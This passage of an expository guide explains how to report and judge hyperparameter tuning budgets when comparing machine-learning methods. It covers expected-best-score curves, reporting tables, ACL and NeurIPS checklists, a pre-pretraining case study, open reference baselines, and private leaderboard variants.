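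The formula also assumes independent trials, as in random search. Suppose an engineer tuned model A by hand, learning from each run, and the scores came in the order 60, 61, 62, 63, 66. The best score after two trials was 61, but the formula gives 63.5 because it assumes the final configuration could have come first. For hand tuning, Bayesian optimization or a search by an AI agent, researchers can instead plot the best score so far in the order of the trials. That plot shows only one search, and another might go differently.

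Stopping poor trials early is compatible with the method if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds before the search.

### When a laboratory can afford five trials

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, applied these curves to small-scale pretraining. They trained a 33-million-parameter Llama-style model 1,024 times, with random values for the learning rate, β₁, β₂, warmup, weight decay and dropout. Near the best settings, the losses closely followed a formula with four constants: the best achievable average loss, the number of settings that effectively matter, the seed noise, and a measure of how common good configurations are. Fitted to only 48 of the runs, the formula gave a useful band beyond 48 trials, whereas the earlier method's band became uninformative after 8.

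This reduces the number of trials the curves need, but 48 is still too many for a large model. At Allen-Zhu's figure of $100,000 a run for a model with 8 billion parameters, they would cost $4.8 million for each method. Even the 31 trials needed for a band that reaches a budget of five would cost $3.1 million. The fit also depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by eye, which would be hard to do with five points.

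A laboratory with five trials per method can't produce a reliable curve, but it can still report much more than the best score:

- Choose the five configurations for each side beforehand, by the same rule, and publish them.
- Print all ten scores in the order of the runs, with their settings.
- Count how often one side wins when each of its trials meets each of the other's. In the example A wins 7 of 25 such pairings, so it is usually worse at a single trial despite its high best score.
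- Give the expected or median best for one to five trials, and say that the sample is too small for confidence bands.
- Run a full random search on a much smaller model and publish that curve too, labelled with the model size, since the ranking may change with scale.

It can also estimate whether the search had finished. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, give a formula for the expected gain from one more random trial:

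expected gain = Σ (i/B)ᴮ (1 − i/B) (v_{i+1} − v_i)

The sum runs from i = 1 to B − 1. In the example the gain is 0.23 points for A and 0.03 for B, so B's search was nearly finished and A's was not. The formula doesn't account for scores above the best one so far, so the true gain may be larger. Navon and Bronstein also prove a limit on the error, but it is too loose to help. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1, it is 6√(ln k / k) for k trials, which is still about 0.5 after 1,000 trials.

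### A reporting template

Dodge and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the best configuration, how they chose the trials and that configuration, and the expected validation performance. They also ask for the hardware, the average running time, the data splits, a validation score for every test score, and a link to the code.

A comparison needs to report these details separately for each method. The table below shows one way to do this for an invented comparison between AdamW and a new optimizer, each used to train a 300-million-parameter Transformer on 6 billion tokens.

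| Item | AdamW | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Learning rate 0.001–0.03; weight decay 0.01–1; warmup 500–4,000 steps | Learning rate 0.0003–0.01; weight decay and warmup as for AdamW; momentum 0.9–0.99 |
| Fixed settings | Batch of 500,000 tokens; cosine schedule ending at zero | Same |
| Source of defaults | Published recipe for a model of this size, cited | The team's own earlier runs |
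| Tuning before this search | None by this team | About 140 runs, 1,540 GPU-hours |
| Trials | 20, drawn at random on a log scale | Same |
| Compute for the search | 200 GPU-hours | 220 GPU-hours |
| Selection metric | Final loss on validation text | Same |
| Reported metric | Final loss on separate test text | Same |
| Seeds | One per trial; five new ones for the winner | Same |
| Failed runs | 2 diverged and count as trials; 1 hardware crash, rerun | 4 diverged and count as trials |
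| Median best validation loss, 1 trial | 3.210 | 3.260 |
| Median best validation loss, 5 trials | 3.112 | 3.108 |
| Best validation loss, 20 trials | 3.097 | 3.074 |
| Test loss of the winner, new seeds | 3.101 ± 0.004 | 3.080 ± 0.004 |

With 20 trials, the median best loss can be read off a sorted list. It is the eleventh-best loss for a budget of one trial and the third-best for a budget of five.

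The median can also include diverged runs. A diverged run has no meaningful loss, so an average would depend on whatever number the researcher put in its place. To compute the median, the researcher only has to rank the run last. Leaving these runs out would favour the new optimizer, which diverged twice as often. A hardware crash has nothing to do with the settings, so the researcher repeats that run.

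An honest abstract for this comparison would report that the new optimizer lowers the loss by 0.7 per cent when each optimizer gets 20 trials, that the two are about equal at five trials, and that AdamW is better at one. The comparison still warrants caution because the new optimizer's search ranges came from the 140 earlier runs.

*FON* (Hu, Pan and Hu, 2026) proposes a language model that works without attention. At 30 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 131, compared with 198 for a Transformer and 153 for Mamba2. All the models shared one set of hyperparameters, which the researchers chose while developing FON. They are unusually open about this, stating that they did not remove any bias it causes and that they leave a separate search for the baselines to future work. Readers therefore know that both baselines may be under-tuned. Reporting the number of runs behind the shared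 settings would also show how much tuning FON received.

### What the conferences ask for

Two of the main checklists come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences include EMNLP. Researchers fill them in when they submit a paper.

ACL Rolling Review, which runs the ACL's peer review, asks three questions that bear on tuning:

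- Question C1 covers the total computational budget. The figure should include all experiments, not just the final runs, and an estimate is better than nothing.
- Question C2 covers the hyperparameter search and the best values. Researchers should report searches that they stopped early or that didn't help, and name the dataset they tuned on.
- Question C3 covers error bars and whether a score is a single run, an average or a maximum. The guidance lists expected validation performance as a useful tool.

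Researchers may answer no if they explain why. None of the three questions requires a separate budget for the baseline, so researchers could answer yes to all three after tuning only their own method.

In its *Paper Checklist*, NeurIPS asks researchers to give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because of failed or preliminary runs. Papers reprint this question with their answers, as *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) does. The first version of the checklist, in 2021, also covered how researchers chose their hyperparameters. Under the checklist's first item, the claims in the abstract should match how far the results can be expected to generalise. This item applies well to a gain that appears only after 20 trials.

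Reporting was poor in 2018, before these checklists. Dodge and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen papers from that year's EMNLP and found that 74 per cent gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 14 per cent gave the search strategy, 10 per cent the number of trials and 8 per cent the ranges searched.

Researchers now at least say that they report more. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, which published each paper's completed checklist. The questions about experiments were among those most often answered yes, far ahead of those about ethics and human participants. When researchers answered no, they also gave their best explanations on these questions. Across the whole checklist, about 45 per cent of the explanations in the main track were empty or no longer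 than ten words, though a short explanation can be sufficient.

These numbers can't be compared directly with those from the 2018 survey, because Dodge and colleagues read the papers, while Jinnath and Zhao mostly counted what researchers had ticked. Jinnath and Zhao did notice that the section a researcher cites sometimes doesn't answer the question. A yes to C2 could mean a full table of trials or one sentence with the final learning rate. Researchers also have a reason to tick yes. An earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found higher acceptance rates for papers with more yes answers.

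Researchers may answer the checklist more carefully if their answers are published. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), later ACL conferences will also publish the answers, and misleading ones can lead to rejection without review.

Some papers can't report their tuning budget because nobody recorded it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) answers no to the NeurIPS question on compute because the local cluster kept no logs, and adds only that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in under 24 hours. Logging every run from the start of a project, with its settings, purpose and GPU-hours, prevents this and takes little effort.

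### The final run's share of the compute

The final runs often use only a small part of the compute needed to produce a result. In the invented comparison, the ten runs with new seeds took 105 GPU-hours, the two searches took 420, and the earlier work on the new optimizer took 1,540. A paper that counted only the final runs would report 5 per cent of the total.

The share of compute used for experiments varies between projects. For SmolLM3, debugging and test runs took about 37 per cent of Hugging Face's GPU-hours. The share is higher at large AI companies, where Denain and Wu conclude that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Hugging Face probably needed fewer experiments because it could build on other laboratories' published recipes. Its figure also covers only one model, while a company's R&D spending includes research that never leads to a release.

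These shares include experimental work on data, architecture and bugs as well as tuning. SmolLM3's 37 per cent, for example, doesn't show how much compute went into choosing the learning rate. To judge a comparison, a reader needs the experimental compute broken down by method, with the baseline's runs listed separately.

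## Judging a published comparison

Most readers of a comparison can't rerun the experiments and never see the runs that failed. They can still check a good deal, because many of the numbers they need are in the paper's appendix and other people's results provide some of the rest.

### Five questions

1. Is the gain larger than the noise? Look for several seeds on both sides. If each method has one run, borrow the noise from a similar study. By the noise in Tencent's baseline runs, for example, a gain of half a point on an average of 12 benchmarks is weak evidence. If the winning run came out of a search, part of its lead is also the selection effect.
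2. Who tuned the baseline, and over what? Look for the number of trials and the ranges for each method, as in the reporting template. If the researchers took the baseline's settings from earlier work, nobody tuned it for this comparison. If its best value lies at the end of a range, the search stopped too early.
3. Which influential setting did nobody vary? Papers seldom answer this, so the reader needs a checklist, such as the settings that a strong AdamW baseline should have tuned, plus initialisation and number format. Cross off what the researchers searched. For each remaining setting, ask whether the two methods might need different values, since a ranking can change with the search space.
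4. Does the baseline match the best known result for its size and data? A baseline that loses to a public model trained on less text is weak, however careful the search was.
5. Does the gain last to the end of training? Compare final checkpoints, after the learning rate has come down, and see whether the gap narrows as the number of tokens grows.

If a gain is no larger than the noise, there is no need to read further. The third question takes the most knowledge to answer, and its answer decided the outcome in the following case.

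### Pre-pretraining on synthetic data

Pre-pretraining is a short training phase on artificial data before ordinary pretraining on text. It is meant to teach the model a general skill, such as working out a rule from examples, so that it then learns language faster.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated the artificial data with grids of 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. At every step, a small neural network with random weights picks each cell's next colour based on the colours around it. The language model reads the successive grids as tokens and predicts the next one. Each sequence uses a new random network, so the model has to infer the rule from the sequence. After 164 million such tokens, Lee and colleagues replaced the embedding and output layers, kept everything else, and trained the model on text.

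With 1.6 billion parameters and 9 billion tokens of web text, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82, or 5.7 per cent. (In terms of loss the gain is only 2.2 per cent, from 2.69 to 2.63.)

The paper does well on most of the five questions. Each method had four seeds, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, so the gap is about forty times the noise. Lee and colleagues searched learning rate and weight decay for both the baseline and the new method. A control that used ordinary web text for the extra phase scored 14.69, no better than the baseline. In a larger run, with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens, the gain was about 6 per cent and held throughout training.

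The researchers also tested whether the synthetic phase merely provides better starting weights. In a model with 400 million parameters, they set the starting weights of the attention layers to imitate those of trained models. Perplexity was 17.81, against 17.83 for the baseline and 16.32 with the synthetic phase, which appeared to rule out that explanation.

However, the test did not vary the initialisation of the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector. The table started with random numbers of standard deviation 1, while the rest of the network used about 0.02. In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues varied this setting in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They used the code that Lee and colleagues had released and trained a 400-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of the same web text.

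With the original initialisation, the synthetic phase improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. Reducing the embeddings' initial standard deviation to 0.02 improved the baseline's perplexity by 9.0 per cent without synthetic data, and adding the synthetic phase then made no difference.

The likely reason is that an AdamW step changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, here about 0.0005. An embedding value of 0.02 can change completely in about 40 steps, while a value of 1 takes about 2,000. This explanation is a conjecture, because Stern and colleagues measured the effect but did not trace its cause.

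The rerun also has weak points. It found a gain of 5.4 per cent at this size, where Lee and colleagues had reported 8.6. Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to details they had to guess, such as the number of layers and the split between training and validation text. They didn't retune the amount of synthetic data after changing the initialisation, so the models trained with synthetic data may have done slightly worse than they could have. They also didn't rerun the models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. The gain at those sizes may have the same cause, but nobody has shown that it does.

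A reader in early 2026 could hardly have answered the fourth question, because there was no well-known reference result for a model of this size on this text. The rerun provided one, and the published baseline was about 9 per cent worse than that result. The fifth question was a weak test here, because a poor starting point can hold a baseline back for a whole run. A gain that lasts may therefore still be a gain over a weak baseline.

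### Charging the synthetic phase for its compute

Lee and colleagues added the synthetic phase on top of a fixed amount of text. The phase took little compute, at 164 million tokens, but a developer could also use that compute to train on more text. Stern and colleagues therefore fixed the total compute and used part of it for synthetic data. They searched hyperparameters and model size for each method at each of three compute budgets, then trained with three seeds.

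The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Shuffle Dyck, another common kind of synthetic data, consists of sequences of interleaved brackets that the model has to match up.

| Data in the extra phase | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra phase | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Web text, 1% of compute | 0.9799 | 0.9232 | 0.8729 |
| Cellular automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
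| Cellular automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |

Synthetic data never beat the baseline. At a share of 5 per cent, cellular automata raised the loss by about 0.4 per cent, many times the variation between seeds. At 1 per cent the losses are nearly equal, so this part of the table can't show that a small synthetic phase does harm. Stern and colleagues ran the search for the cellular automata at the smallest budget twice, once with a language model proposing the settings and once with a standard Bayesian method. The best losses were 0.9780 and 0.9808, a difference about three times the 0.0009 between the baseline and the 1 per cent run.

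The searches weren't quite equal either. The synthetic phase doubled the number of settings to tune, but each search had the same limit of 30 trials, which probably left the synthetic side slightly worse tuned. Even so, better tuning would have to lower its loss by about 2 per cent to restore a gain as large as Lee and colleagues reported, and nothing in the table suggests that it could.

Synthetic data also gave no advantage in two further tests. In the first, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, about 57 per parameter, and neither kind of synthetic data improved its loss or its benchmark average. In the second, only 100 million tokens of text were available, so the baseline had to repeat them to use its compute, and it did better than every synthetic dataset.

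The third question applies to the critics too. Stern and colleagues trained without weight decay throughout. In Jeha and colleagues' Arabic experiments, tuning weight decay together with the learning rate improved models trained on repeated text by more than most of the gaps in the table. Weight decay would presumably help both sides of the comparison, but nobody knows whether it would help them equally.

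### What is left of the gain

The synthetic phase still helps when text is very scarce and the compute it uses isn't counted. Stern and colleagues trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of text, and compared the synthetic phase with the best baseline from three initialisations. Both kinds of synthetic data lowered the loss at 50 and 100 million tokens. At 1 billion, the gain was within the noise, but it would have looked real against a baseline from either of the poorer initialisations.

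These small-scale gains took a lot of extra compute. At 50 million tokens of text, the best run with cellular automata first trained on 500 million tokens of synthetic data. The benchmark scores are also less convincing than the loss. On a suite of 22 benchmarks where guessing scores 0, the Shuffle Dyck run scored 0.032 and its baseline 0.024. But the baselines with the other two initialisations scored 0.030 and 0.031, so most of the gain disappears against either of them.

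Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) provide the best remaining evidence for the method in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four text mixtures, after a Shuffle Dyck phase that used about 5 per cent as many tokens as the text. At 3 billion parameters, the phase raised the average of ten benchmarks, grouped into four categories, by 1.3 points. A control trained on the same amount of extra text instead gained 0.2 points. In longer runs of 100 billion tokens, the gains from the phase were 1.6 points on one text mixture and 1.2 on another.

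Most of these figures come from single runs, but Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one 3-billion-parameter comparison with three seeds. The gains were about 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds in that setup. They don't claim a gain in validation loss, which makes their result easier to reconcile with the compute-matched tests.

However, they trained almost everything with one shared recipe and never varied the initialisation. The benchmark gain could therefore have the same cause as the perplexity gain, or it could be real. Two more runs at 3 billion parameters with a different initialisation, one with the synthetic phase and one without, would do much to settle this. At the reported 1,136 GPU-hours per 21-billion-token run, the two would take about 2,300 in total.

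Yamaguchi and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the checkpoint. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On one 500-million-parameter model, the synthetic phase appeared to raise the BLiMP score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but lowered it by 0.3 when averaged over the second half of training. The BLiMP difference changed sign between these two measures in six of the twelve combinations of model size and text, while the average difference across the ten benchmarks never did.

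Other researchers had already found the gain unstable from seed to seed. An influential 2025 study had reported that pre-pretraining on brackets saves 33 per cent of the training tokens, based on a single run of a billion-parameter model. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested similar methods on six European languages with two tokenizers and four artificial languages, which gives 48 setups for their smallest model. They ran each setup with three seeds.

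| | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama tokenizer (24 setups) | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma tokenizer (24 setups) | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If the phase had no effect, each run would be equally likely to gain or lose, and about 3 of 24 setups would gain in all three runs. The Gemma tokenizer results look much like that. With the Llama tokenizer, the effect is clearly positive, though the setups aren't independent because those for the same language share baseline runs. One artificial language produced gains in all three runs for all six languages. A paper based on a single run with the Gemma tokenizer could have reported either a gain or a loss.

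Riazhskykh and colleagues trained on only 655 million tokens, fewer than three per parameter, and used one learning rate. Their results are weak evidence about well-trained models, but they show how much evidence was missing from a claim of 33 per cent based on a single run.

### Checking a baseline against open references

A reader can answer the fourth question without a GPU if somebody has already trained a good model of the same size on the same data. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) published such models for this purpose in *open-sci-ref-0.01*. They trained ordinary Transformers with 130 million, 400 million, 1.3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on eight public datasets, for up to a trillion tokens, and released the checkpoints, logs and scores.

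They tuned the recipe with 50-billion-token runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, adjusted it for longer runs, and used it at all four sizes. They then checked it by comparing their 1.7-billion-parameter models with reference models from Hugging Face. On C4, a standard collection of web text, their model averaged 54.8 per cent on five benchmarks after 300 billion tokens, while Hugging Face's averaged 50.6 per cent after 350 billion. A paper that used the Hugging Face model as its C4 baseline could therefore have gained four points from a better recipe alone. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the difference was less than one point.

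To compare models trained on different amounts of text, they estimate the compute of each run as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

and line the models up by this number. The table shows models with 1.7 billion parameters and their average accuracy on eleven English benchmarks.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | Multilingual | 4 trillion | 41 | 52% |
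| Hugging Face reference | FineWeb-Edu | 350 billion | 3.6 | 54% |
| open-sci-ref | FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 3.1 | 55% |
| open-sci-ref | FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 10 | 56% |
| open-sci-ref | Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 10 | 66% |
| SmolLM2 | Its own mixture | 11 trillion | 113 | 66% |

The small EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, would make a weak baseline on these tests. It used about 13 times as much compute as the smaller FineWeb-Edu reference run and scored lower. This is partly because up to half of its text wasn't English, but its English text alone was more than six times as much as the reference run's. Its weakness also distorts comparisons across sizes. A line from the small EuroLLM to the 9-billion-parameter version rises steeply because the small model is poor, which makes the recipe look as if it scales well.

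To compare a baseline with the references, a reader needs the baseline's parameter count, number of training tokens, training data, and scores on the same benchmarks with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. If the baseline scores below a reference trained on similar data with no more compute, it is probably under-tuned.

This test can identify a poorly tuned baseline, but it can't confirm that a baseline is well tuned. A baseline that matches the reference may still be short of its best, since the researchers tuned at one size and don't guarantee that their models make the best use of their compute. The references also cover only eight datasets, and perplexities from different text or tokenizers aren't comparable. The test therefore couldn't have caught the weak baseline in the pre-pretraining paper, which used a ninth dataset.

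### Tables of released models

Tables that compare finished models from different laboratories are harder to judge because the models differ in data, compute, architecture and tuning. Laboratories rarely disclose all of these, and the amount of hyperparameter search is the least visible.

A published table of scores can support the claim that one model answered more of the test questions than another under the same prompts, which is enough for someone choosing a model to download. Noise from training seeds doesn't matter here because the weights are fixed, but noise from the choice of questions does. A score of 66 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points.

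This kind of comparison can't show why a model won. *open-sci-ref-0.01* lists Google's Gemma 2, which has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, at 68 per cent. It lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, at 67 per cent. By the formula above, Gemma used a fifth of the compute. But Google trained Gemma partly to imitate a larger model, and the formula leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. Gemma and Qwen also learned from different, undisclosed text.

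Training data alone can have a very large effect. The table includes two open-sci-ref models trained on a trillion tokens each, with the same size and recipe, but the one trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia's filtered and partly rewritten web text, has an average score ten points higher. About two thirds of that lead comes from two of the eleven tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, both multiple-choice. *open-sci-ref-0.01* attributes the MMLU result to passages in the Nvidia dataset that resemble instructions, which probably teach the model to handle multiple-choice questions. A reader who saw only the model names and averages might have credited the architecture for the difference.

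Claims about causes need models that differ in only one known way. Some laboratories release families of such models, for example the open-sci-ref models trained on eight datasets. Claims about efficiency need at least the parameter and token counts, and even then the claims are rough.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards add a form of search that readers can't see. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. In their simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points.

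Arena's operators replied that choosing the best of several models is legitimate. They said the simulation was like treating the best three-point shooter in basketball as an average player who got lucky. They also argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which correct for any luck in its early rating.

The two sides seem to be describing different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If 27 variants were equally good, the best would gain only about 13 points from luck, and that gain would disappear as new votes came in. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the difference between them would have to be real. The operators are therefore right that luck explains little of a large gain. But if the variants really differ,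 testing 27 of them amounts to hyperparameter tuning on the leaderboard, and a laboratory that submits one model hasn't had the same tuning budget.

A published rating may belong to a model that nobody can download. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, adapted for conversation, reached second place on Arena. The version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena added it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed their rules. Readers of a leaderboard should check that the listed model is the one they can use, and ask how many versions its maker tried.

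### A stated budget outside language

The same questions apply to foundation models for tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with a column to predict. The conventional method is gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and need some tuning for each dataset. TabPFN is a Transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training.

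Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, reported that TabPFN, running for 2.8 seconds, outperformed an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods tuned for four hours. The claim covers classification on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It is easier to judge than most claims about language models because it includes the baseline's tuning budget, which is about 5,000 times TabPFN's running time. Readers can use these figures to judge how the result applies to the time they have per table.

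The comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain TabPFN. That is fair for a user who downloads the finished model, but not for a laboratory deciding whether to build one. The comparison also doesn't cover larger tables.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated benchmark, tests many methods on tables of different sizes, with and without tuning. Foundation models did best on the smaller datasets. Boosted trees remained strong contenders overall, though other neural networks caught up with them when given more time and allowed to combine several tuned configurations into one prediction. With a table of 100,000 rows and a day of computing time, it is therefore still worth tuning boosted trees.
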